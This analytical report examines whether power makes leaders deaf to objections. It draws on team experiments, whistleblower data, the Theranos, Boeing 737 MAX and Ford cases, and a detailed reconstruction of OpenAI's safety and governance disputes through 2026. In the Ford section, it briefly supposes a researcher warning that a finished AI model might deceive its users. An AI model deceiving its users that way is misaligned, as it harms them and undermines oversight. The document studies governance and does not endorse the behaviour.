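The next experiment separated the feeling of power from the title of leader. Forty-eight teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery in which eight of the clues were each known to only one member. One person in every team wrote about either having power or a trip to the supermarket, and in half the teams that person also wore a name tag marked "LEADER". When the labelled leader had written about power, 25 percent of teams identified the murderer, compared with 75 percent when the leader had written about the supermarket. In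 teams without a labelled leader, the writing task made no reliable difference.

Teammates found the people who had written about power slightly more autocratic whether or not they wore the tag, but those people did noticeably more of the talking only when they wore it. Tost and colleagues conclude that a domineering manner is harmful when others defer to it, and that they defer to a title. On this account, structural power and a sense of power are harmful in combination, so a confident researcher with no authority may annoy others in a meeting without silencing them.

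In the last experiment, 38 teams chose a chief financial officer from three candidates. The best candidate looked poor until the members combined what each knew. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power chose correctly, while five of the nine teams with a neutral leader did. Another group of leaders received a short note saying that every member had something unique to contribute. With the note, teams did about equally well whether or not their leader felt powerful. Such a note would be a very easy remedy, but the statistical test of whether it changed the effect of power on decisions fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

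These experiments have an advantage over much of the research on power because they compared powerful leaders with neutral ones. But their effects are hard to take at face value. The gap in talking time on the Everest task was about 2.8 standard deviations, an enormous effect for a few sentences written the day before. Francesca Gino is one of the researchers, and Many Co-Authors lists all three studies as hers, along with all four in the earlier paper on power and expert advice. Harvard's misconduct findings were about other papers. Until an independent team repeats the experiments, they are best used to describe how a leader could lose information in a meeting, not to estimate how much he would lose.

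### Managers who doubt themselves

In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel studied managerial self-efficacy, a manager's belief that he can meet the demands of his role. In a workplace study, managers with lower self-efficacy asked for input less often, and their employees spoke up less. The research on advice suggests a different problem, that leaders stop listening because they are too sure of themselves.

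A follow-up experiment made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants were less inclined to ask employees for their views, judged an employee who spoke up more harshly, and were less willing to put his suggestion into practice. Defensiveness explained these reactions, because the suggestion threatened participants who doubted their ability.

This complicates the claim that confidence keeps leaders from listening, but doesn't contradict it. See and colleagues measured how sure people were of particular estimates, while Fast and colleagues studied whether managers felt equal to their jobs. An executive can have both problems if he is certain that a model is safe but privately doubts that he can run a company that has grown tenfold in three years.

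Overconfidence and insecurity call for different handling. A test result that would persuade an overconfident executive may make an insecure one more defensive if he hears it in front of colleagues, because he fears what it reveals about him. Taking away some of his power could also make him feel more threatened, so a weaker chief executive will not necessarily listen better.

Insecurity may do more damage among middle managers than among executives. Most objections pass through at least one manager before they reach an executive, and fast-growing companies often promote specialists who have never managed anyone. A new manager who takes a researcher's warning as criticism of his own work can block the warning without the chief executive ever hearing about it.

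### Theranos

Theranos, a California company, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, controlled it through shares with extra votes, which she agreed to give up in 2018 when she settled fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Power at Theranos was about as concentrated as it is at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies.

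Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at Theranos, testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he had urged her to delay the launch of the tests in Walgreens pharmacies because they were not ready. He objected in the days before the launch, but Theranos went ahead in September 2013. His objection had reached the person who could delay the launch while there was still time, so it stopped at the step where it was weighed.

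More junior staff also spoke up. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified that the company's devices often failed quality checks and that staff discarded inconvenient results. She took her concerns to managers, including Sunny Balwani, the company's president, and resigned in 2014 after about six months. Her colleague Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes directly. He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that Holmes passed his email to Balwani, who replied scornfully and attacked his competence. Balwani was also Holmes's romantic partner at the time, so neither could independently judge a complaint about the other.

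Shultz had access to the board that few employees have, because his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was a director. George Shultz heard his account and sided with Holmes. Even if he had believed his grandson, Holmes had enough votes to replace any director who turned against her. Theranos's lawyers later pursued both Shultz and Cheung. Cheung went to federal regulators in 2015, and inspectors found laboratory problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy.

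Theranos is good evidence that control lets a leader keep refusing to act on a warning after her own experts, junior staff and a director have all heard it. It is much weaker evidence that power impairs judgment, because a leader who deceives people about a product may fully understand the objections to it. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. If she knew that her critics were right, better perspective-taking or less confidence would not have helped.

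### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not recover. A September 2020 investigation by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several warnings that stopped at different points.

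In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The result was recorded, and several of the Boeing employees who checked designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration knew about it, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

Late in 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, which was almost exactly the problem that later contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. The question stayed among engineers, who judged that the design met the certification requirements, and the system kept its single sensor. The concern apparently never reached a senior executive as an objection, so no senior executive could have refused it.

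Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, got further. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that the company should pause production. The two men met the next month, but production continued. Pierson retired, and after the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. His objection stopped when the programme head weighed it against the delivery schedule. Investigators have not traced either crash to conditions in the factory, so Pierson may have been right about the factory without having identified the cause of the crashes.

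The House committee's staff also obtained a Boeing survey from November 2016, while the aircraft was going through certification. Some respondents worked on the regulator's behalf, and their job was to raise objections. Of these employees, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing had no founder with special shares. Each share carried one vote, and large investment funds held much of the stock. Dennis Muilenburg was both chairman and chief executive, but the board took the chairmanship from him in October 2019 and dismissed him that December. The board had the power to act but lacked the information it needed. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over their legal duties. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had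 no means of receiving employees' complaints about it. The judge had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case.

Warnings can therefore fail even when nobody controls the shareholder vote. At Boeing, managers at many levels were under pressure to cut costs, meet schedules and compete with Airbus. Each had enough power over the people below him to stop an objection, which a chart of the company's shareholders would not have shown.

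### Ford

Alan Mulally became chief executive of Ford in September 2006, in a year when the company lost more than $12 billion. According to Bryce Hoffman's history, *American Icon* (2012), Mulally asked his executives to mark their projects green, yellow or red at a weekly meeting, and for weeks nearly everything was green. Then Mark Fields, who ran the business in the Americas, put a red mark on the launch of a new car, the Edge, which he had held back because of a possible mechanical fault.

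Other executives expected Mulally to punish Fields. Mulally applauded him and asked who could help, and colleagues offered suggestions. Over the next few weeks their own charts began to show yellow and red. Fields kept his job and succeeded Mulally in 2014. This is a chilling effect in reverse, because everyone who saw Fields rewarded learned what to expect if they spoke up.

Mulally had the authority to dismiss everyone at the table, so a leader can hold power over subordinates without silencing them. But the Ford family held 40 percent of the votes and could challenge him. He was also new, so bad news about the Edge did not reflect on his own decisions. And nobody disputed that the car might have a fault or that it was worth fixing before customers drove it. An AI researcher who says that a finished model might deceive its users is asking the people who chose to build it for a longer delay,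 on weaker evidence. The story also comes largely from executives who had reason to remember it favorably.

### What usually happens to people who report

Individual cases can't show what an employee should expect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of the externally detected cases than any other group. A 2009 draft of the paper, *Who Blows the Whistle*, puts their share at 17 percent of 152 cases, ahead of the media and industry regulators at 13 percent each and auditors at 10.5 percent.

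In 82 percent of the cases where one of those employees was named, the whistleblower alleged that he had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen his responsibilities change significantly. This figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts and covers few cases, since employees exposed only about 26 of the 152 frauds (17 percent) and some stayed anonymous. The pattern is similar for auditors, for whom the draft uses company records. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15 percent of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing anything.

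The 82 percent figure comes only from frauds that became public, so it doesn't measure the chance that an employee who raises a concern will suffer for it. If an employee warned her manager and the company quietly corrected its accounts, her case isn't in the data, and she was probably treated better than the whistleblowers who are. Dyck and colleagues also point out that the whistleblowers they could observe had chosen to speak, presumably because they expected to gain more than they lost. Colleagues who stayed silent might have been treated worse if they had spoken. The first bias would make the figure too high and the second would make it too low, and nobody knows which is larger.

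The draft estimates that people who stood to gain a financial reward were 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. This group included healthcare employees, because people who report false claims on the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Easy access to inside information also raised the chance of exposing a fraud, by 15 points. Staff at AI labs have that access, but a danger in an unreleased model usually involves no false bill to the government, so they would lack the best-documented financial reason to speak.

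The evidence is less bleak for reports that stay inside the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. They found that companies whose employees used the hotlines more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines afterwards. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article on the research, they reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over three years.

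The hotlines may not be the cause. Employees who trust their managers are more likely to report problems, and managers who earn that trust may give people fewer reasons to sue. Many hotline reports also concern harassment or expenses, which are easier to confirm than a prediction about an AI model. Even so, the result suggests that a high number of objections isn't a reliable sign of a badly run lab. A lab that recorded two objections last year could have very few problems, or its staff could have stopped reporting them.

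### Why famous failures can't show that power causes deafness

After a disaster, investigators look for a warning that someone ignored, and in a large organisation they nearly always find one. Thousands of people worked on the 737 MAX, and they must have raised many concerns that turned out not to matter. The engineer's 2015 question about the single sensor stands out now because the sensor failed, but the people who answered it had to judge it among many others without knowing that would happen.

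Choosing cases by how they ended causes a second problem. Imagine 1,000 companies that each receive one serious safety objection. In 200 of them a founder controls the votes, and in the other 800 nobody does. Suppose that power has no effect, so leaders in both groups reject 60 percent of objections, and that 5 percent of rejections end in disaster. The founder-controlled companies will have 6 disasters and the others 24. Someone who studies only those six will find that a powerful leader rejected a warning in every case, which will look like strong evidence that power makes leaders ignore objections, even though founders rejected them exactly as often as the other leaders did.

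The important comparison is between the two groups' rejection rates, which can't be calculated from disasters alone. Calculating them also requires counting the objections that leaders accepted and those they rejected without any harm following. Accepted objections are especially easy to miss, because nothing visible happens when a leader prevents a disaster. Dyck and colleagues face the same gap in studying fraud. They say they cannot judge how well internal controls work, because a fraud that a company stops early never enters their data.

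Even a fair count of rejections could mislead if some leaders receive different objections from others. Founders may run younger companies that take larger risks, and so receive more warnings, both strong and weak. Staff may bring an intimidating leader only the objections they are surest of, so that leader could accept a higher share than a more approachable one while hearing far fewer. An investigator would need to know how strong each objection looked when staff raised it, ideally as rated by someone who doesn't know what happened next.

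A regulator who wants to learn how a lab treats objections should ask for every one raised in a fixed period, including those that were trivial, mistaken or accepted by executives. An anonymous staff survey covering the same period would help show how many concerns were never recorded.

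## Reconstructing the disputes at OpenAI, 2019 to 2025

Outsiders have no complete list of the objections OpenAI's staff have raised, but they know a great deal about its disputes, largely because Elon Musk sued the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and later accused Altman and the president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. According to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, the evidence included partial depositions (sworn pretrial interviews) of Altman and three people who had voted to remove him.

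In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, so no court has decided whether the witnesses were right about Altman. Their testimony is more reliable than anonymous quotations in the press because lying under oath is a crime. But witnesses can misremember, and several had interests in the outcome. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, have each founded an AI company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Altman's former colleagues to discredit him.

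The table answers the same questions for each dispute that became public.

| Dispute | Objection and objector | Channel | OpenAI's answer, and what changed | What happened to the objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures to Anthropic, 2020 | Dario Amodei and colleagues disagreed with the leaders' direction | Talks with executives | Altman wished them well; no known concession | Left and founded a rival |
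| Removal of Altman, 2023 | Sutskever and three outside directors did not trust what Altman told them | A memo to directors, then a board vote | Altman denied deceiving the board and returned; a review and a hotline followed | Three of the four lost their board seats |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | Security was too weak to stop foreign spies | A memo to colleagues and executives, then to directors | OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal | Received a warning, then lost his job |
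| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Jan Leike said that safety research lacked computing and priority | Internal requests, then public posts | Altman agreed that more was needed; OpenAI dissolved the team and set up a safety committee | Resigned and joined Anthropic |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Departing staff objected to a lifelong ban on criticism | Refusal to sign, then the press | Altman apologised; OpenAI withdrew the terms | OpenAI promised to leave their vested equity alone |
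| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of two labs said they could not safely warn the public | Open letter | OpenAI pointed to its hotline and later published a policy | Most had already left |
| Complaint to the securities regulator, 2024 | Anonymous whistleblowers said that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged reporting | Complaint to the regulator | OpenAI said its policy protected such reports and it had changed its terms | Unknown |

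### The departures that led to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had wanted to develop AI more cautiously under leaders he trusted, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. People often describe the split as a protest against OpenAI's commercial turn, which began in 2019 when the company created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, but Amodei said the Microsoft deal was not the reason. Altman gave a milder explanation at the time, saying that Amodei shared OpenAI's goal of responsible AI and that the new project would probably focus more on research than on products.

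Sutskever's testimony also describes a struggle over control. In a 2023 memo for OpenAI's directors, he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In October 2025, he testified that he didn't know exactly what the conditions were, but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

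Sutskever was not a neutral witness, since he titled that part of the memo "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", naming himself as a party to the dispute. But if his account is right, Altman could have refused Amodei's demands without rejecting any argument about safety. Amodei might equally have demanded control because he thought the existing leaders were careless. A written record of Amodei's conditions and his reasons for them would help settle this. On Sutskever's account, Altman heard Amodei but failed to answer him, which is a failure of receptivity even if Altman should have refused the demands.

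### How the concerns about Altman reached the board

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. The four were Sutskever and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but did not think it feasible until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, one or all of them asked for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to all three in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)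 describes a year of collecting evidence, but in his deposition Sutskever said he spent the year thinking about removal and prepared the memo on request.

Senior people can stay silent too, though employee silence is usually thought of as a problem for junior staff. Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director, and he waited to speak up until he could see that there were enough votes on the board.

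The outside directors also had complaints. Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman followed a pattern in his behavior, including his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds that she accused him of manipulating board processes. One example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that the directors found out from social media, while Slashdot reports that Toner found out after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, management had not told her. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman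 sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

Altman rejected these accounts, telling the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

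### The safety objection inside the dispute

Most of Sutskever's memo concerned how Altman managed people, but one part concerned reviews by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal OpenAI body that assessed new models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about this review for GPT-4 Turbo. Murati gave evidence on what appears to be the same episode. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the board, and that he was not telling the truth.

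Murati's account is first-hand, but Sutskever said that he had learned of the episode from her, had never asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the review. Musk's lawyers told the jury that it had not. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that they also asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and he answered that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that the model skipped the review, because he was told to assume it had. The testimony therefore supports the claim that Altman misled an executive about a safety review, but not the claim that the model skipped one.

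In her testimony, McCauley explained how the wider complaint bears on safety. She said OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". She objected to the board losing its ability to check for danger, and that objection applies whether or not any particular model is dangerous.

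### Toner, Murati and the treatment of critics

Toner had also criticised OpenAI publicly in an October 2023 academic paper, written with two co-authors, that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot. The *New York Times* reported that November that Altman had complained the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

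Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed removing Toner from the board, and that he supported the idea at one point. He thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Within weeks he was voting alongside her. Because Sutskever reacted similarly while already considering Altman's removal, Altman's reaction isn't clear evidence of hostility to safety concerns. What Altman reportedly did next is harder to defend. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article from May 2026, describes testimony that Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

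Sutskever's memo also had a section alleging "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman feedback. Murati testified that Altman undermined her and set executives against one another. Sutskever never spoke to Diane Yoon, an executive who had attended some of the relevant meetings and could have supported or contradicted the allegation. Murati stayed in her post until she left the company in September 2024.

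The testimony also gives Murati a larger part in the crisis than she had admitted. In March 2024, the *New York Times* reported that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board. She replied in a note to staff, posted by *Times* reporter Isaac (2024), that she had never approached the board and had only answered directors who asked. But most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, and he testified that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts can be literally true if she gave the material to Sutskever rather than to the outside directors, although he was a director too.

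News reports disagree about whom she meant in one of her best-known remarks. Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. She probably meant Altman, because Musk had left the board before she joined the company.

### The staff letter and Altman's return

Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, signed too, and testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Murati also wanted Altman to stay, despite what she had told Sutskever, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

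The letter doesn't show that 700 people had found the directors' concerns baseless, because the directors had barely explained themselves. Employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which they were unlikely to get if OpenAI collapsed. McCauley testified that directors received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", so some employees may have heard only one side.

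The directors also gave the staff reasons to distrust them. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever thought her answer could be right in extreme circumstances, but definitely not in these. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He opposed it, and the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles.

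Altman agreed to return on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. According to Fortune (2023), Altman wrote that OpenAI was discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, though many people had taken his departure for a protest.

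### What the law firm's review established

The new board set up a committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who had joined as part of the deal for Altman's return. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. The law firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not motivated it.

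This is OpenAI's best evidence that its leaders did not suppress a safety objection. But Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, points out that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust, and the company did not publish the full report. Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale dealt with the allegation about the Deployment Safety Board. A finding about the directors' motives also doesn't establish whether they could oversee safety while they distrusted the chief executive.

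Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Sutskever has accepted some of the criticism of the old board's methods. He called the process rushed, blamed the directors' inexperience, and said he had learned to investigate second-hand knowledge before relying on it. His memo named people the directors might question, but he never talked to the other directors about following up on those names. Better preparation might have persuaded more of the staff, but the directors kept their inquiries quiet because they expected Altman to stop them.

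Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The crisis therefore gave them a new way to raise objections, although it also removed three of the people who had raised them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI could not protect its most important secrets from foreign spies. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that colleagues and some executives had found it useful. After a security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of directors, and the human resources department formally warned him for doing so.

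OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and press reports at the time said it accused him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI regarded part of it as confidential. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a major reason it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. Aschenbrenner, who had not signed the staff letter during the board crisis, said the investigation before his dismissal included questions about his loyalty and his conduct during that crisis.

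An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. She added that the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Even if that is true, the directors did not necessarily know about the weaknesses he described.

Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they dispute whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for that alone. How it treated other employees who shared similar documents would be good evidence. If his account of the warning is accurate, it is stronger evidence than the dismissal of how OpenAI treated internal objections, because he received it for taking a security concern to the people responsible for overseeing management.

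### The Superalignment team and its computing resources

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would give the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 percent of the computing it had "secured to date". *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, the team had never received anything close to that share and leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

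Leike resigned that month. He wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, sometimes struggling to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer response, he and Brockman defended the company's record and said they would accept release delays to meet their safety standard. OpenAI dissolved the team and described this as integrating the team's work into research across the company.

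The dispute about computing is hard to judge partly because OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. Suppose the company could use 100 units of computing a year in mid-2023 and doubled its capacity every year. A promise of 20 units a year would take up 20 percent of its computing at first, 10 percent a year later and 5 percent a year after that. If OpenAI meant 20 units in total, spread over four years, the team was promised only 5 units a year. In August 2024, after several US senators had asked about the pledge, Altman gave a third version, in which at least 20 percent of computing would go to safety work across the whole company. Under that version OpenAI could keep its promise after the team had gone, especially if it decided for itself what counted as safety work.

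Rosie Campbell, who worked on a separate team studying OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI, described a similar loss at the trial. OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024 and let its members look for other jobs in the company. She left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but OpenAI had dissolved that team in May 2024.

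OpenAI did make one potentially costly concession. Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, it set up a safety and security committee of the board that included Altman. That September, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay releases.

### The exit agreements

On the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

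Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. *Vox* also reported that OpenAI had pressed former employees to sign when they asked for more time or resisted the terms.

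OpenAI withdrew the terms within days. It released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, and said it would not cancel vested equity. This is the clearest concession in any of these disputes, and it removed a real obstacle to speaking out. But departing employees had objected before without success, so it was probably publicity that led OpenAI to act.

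Altman said that OpenAI never used the provision, but this offers limited reassurance because the threat alone could keep former staff silent.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven had left OpenAI, four still worked there and signed anonymously, and two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many dangers from AI don't involve breaking the law. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not punish employees who go public after other channels fail.

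OpenAI answered that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. That October it published its policy on raising concerns. The hotline met part of one request, but it belonged to the company and did not connect employees to outside experts. OpenAI did not accept that employees could disclose confidential information when internal channels had failed. Its worry was reasonable, because the employee would decide whether the channels had failed, and rivals or foreign governments could use what she published.

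A month after the letter, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, so if the allegations were true, OpenAI had broken the law as well as discouraged criticism. The company replied that its policy protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit terms. This addressed future agreements but left open whether the old ones were legal.

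### Whether Altman listened less after November 2023

Altman returned from the crisis with less formal power, since he had no board seat until March 2024. But his practical power had grown, because anyone considering dismissing him again now knew that most of the staff might leave too. If power makes leaders less receptive to objections, OpenAI's safety staff should have found it harder to be heard afterwards.

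Some of the evidence fits. Leike dated the worst of his team's difficulties to the months after Altman's return, and OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the same period. Testing also seems to have become more hurried. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed an important set of safety tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. GPT-4o was a smaller advance on earlier models than GPT-4 had been, so it may have needed less testing.

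Other evidence suggests that the problem began before the crisis. The launch of ChatGPT, the alleged lie about the safety review and Amodei's unanswered conditions all came earlier. Campbell described a gradual shift from research towards commercial products over her years at the company. The hotline, the new exit terms and the safety committee all came after Altman's return.

Most of these concessions required little of OpenAI. They gave staff more ways to object, but OpenAI seems to have conceded much less when an objection called for scarce computing power or a later launch. In May 2025, it made a larger concession when it dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Twelve former employees had opposed the plan in a court filing the month before, but OpenAI attributed its decision to discussions with civic leaders and with two state attorneys general, who had the legal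 power to obstruct the plan.

The exit agreements also distort any comparison of the two periods. Suppose 40 people with a serious safety concern left OpenAI in the two years before May 2024, and another 40 in the two years after. If 5 percent of the first group spoke publicly and 30 percent of the second did, the number of public critics would rise from 2 to 12 even if Altman listened as well as before. Some of the apparent decline in his willingness to listen may have come from OpenAI's decision to let former employees speak publicly.

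The crisis also changed who was left to object. Sutskever rarely if ever came to the office afterwards, so the Superalignment team lost its most influential ally. If Altman rejected more objections after the crisis, that may be partly because the remaining objectors had less standing. The company was also growing quickly, and its commercial teams wanted more computing power.

Public evidence therefore makes a decline plausible but doesn't establish one. To test for one, an investigator would need all the recorded objections, not just the famous ones, from about two years on either side of the crisis. The people rating the objections' strength should not know which period each came from. The investigator could then compare how leaders handled equally strong objections in the two periods.

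Computing records would be especially useful because they show what leaders gave up as well as what they said. Suppose OpenAI granted 60 percent of the Superalignment team's computing requests before November 2023 and 40 percent afterwards. The drop could reflect a loss of interest in safety or a general shortage of computing. If grants to other research teams fell from 70 to 50 percent over the same months, a shortage would explain the drop just as well. If they stayed at 70 percent, the case that leaders had turned away from safety work would be much stronger, although the investigator would still have to check that the Superalignment team had not started asking for more.

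Some of the other records already exist, including the full WilmerHale report, the Deployment Safety Board's decisions with each model's release date, and the file on Aschenbrenner's dismissal. OpenAI created the hotline after the crisis, so its logs would help only with the later period. For events before then, an investigator would have to rely on old messages and interviews with former employees, who have been freer to speak since May 2024.

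## Reconstructing the disputes at OpenAI in 2026

By the start of 2026, OpenAI's staff had more ways to raise safety objections than in 2023. The largest dispute of 2026 was about how far staff could go in working with outside safety experts, and it ended with OpenAI dismissing three researchers.

### The February and July reorganisations

In February, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. The team, which Altman had announced in September 2024, was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

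OpenAI's Mission Alignment team promoted the company's purpose instead of doing technical research, though The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment. No safety objection from the team has become public. The team's closure may mean that OpenAI's leaders cared less about that work, but it isn't evidence that they rejected a warning.

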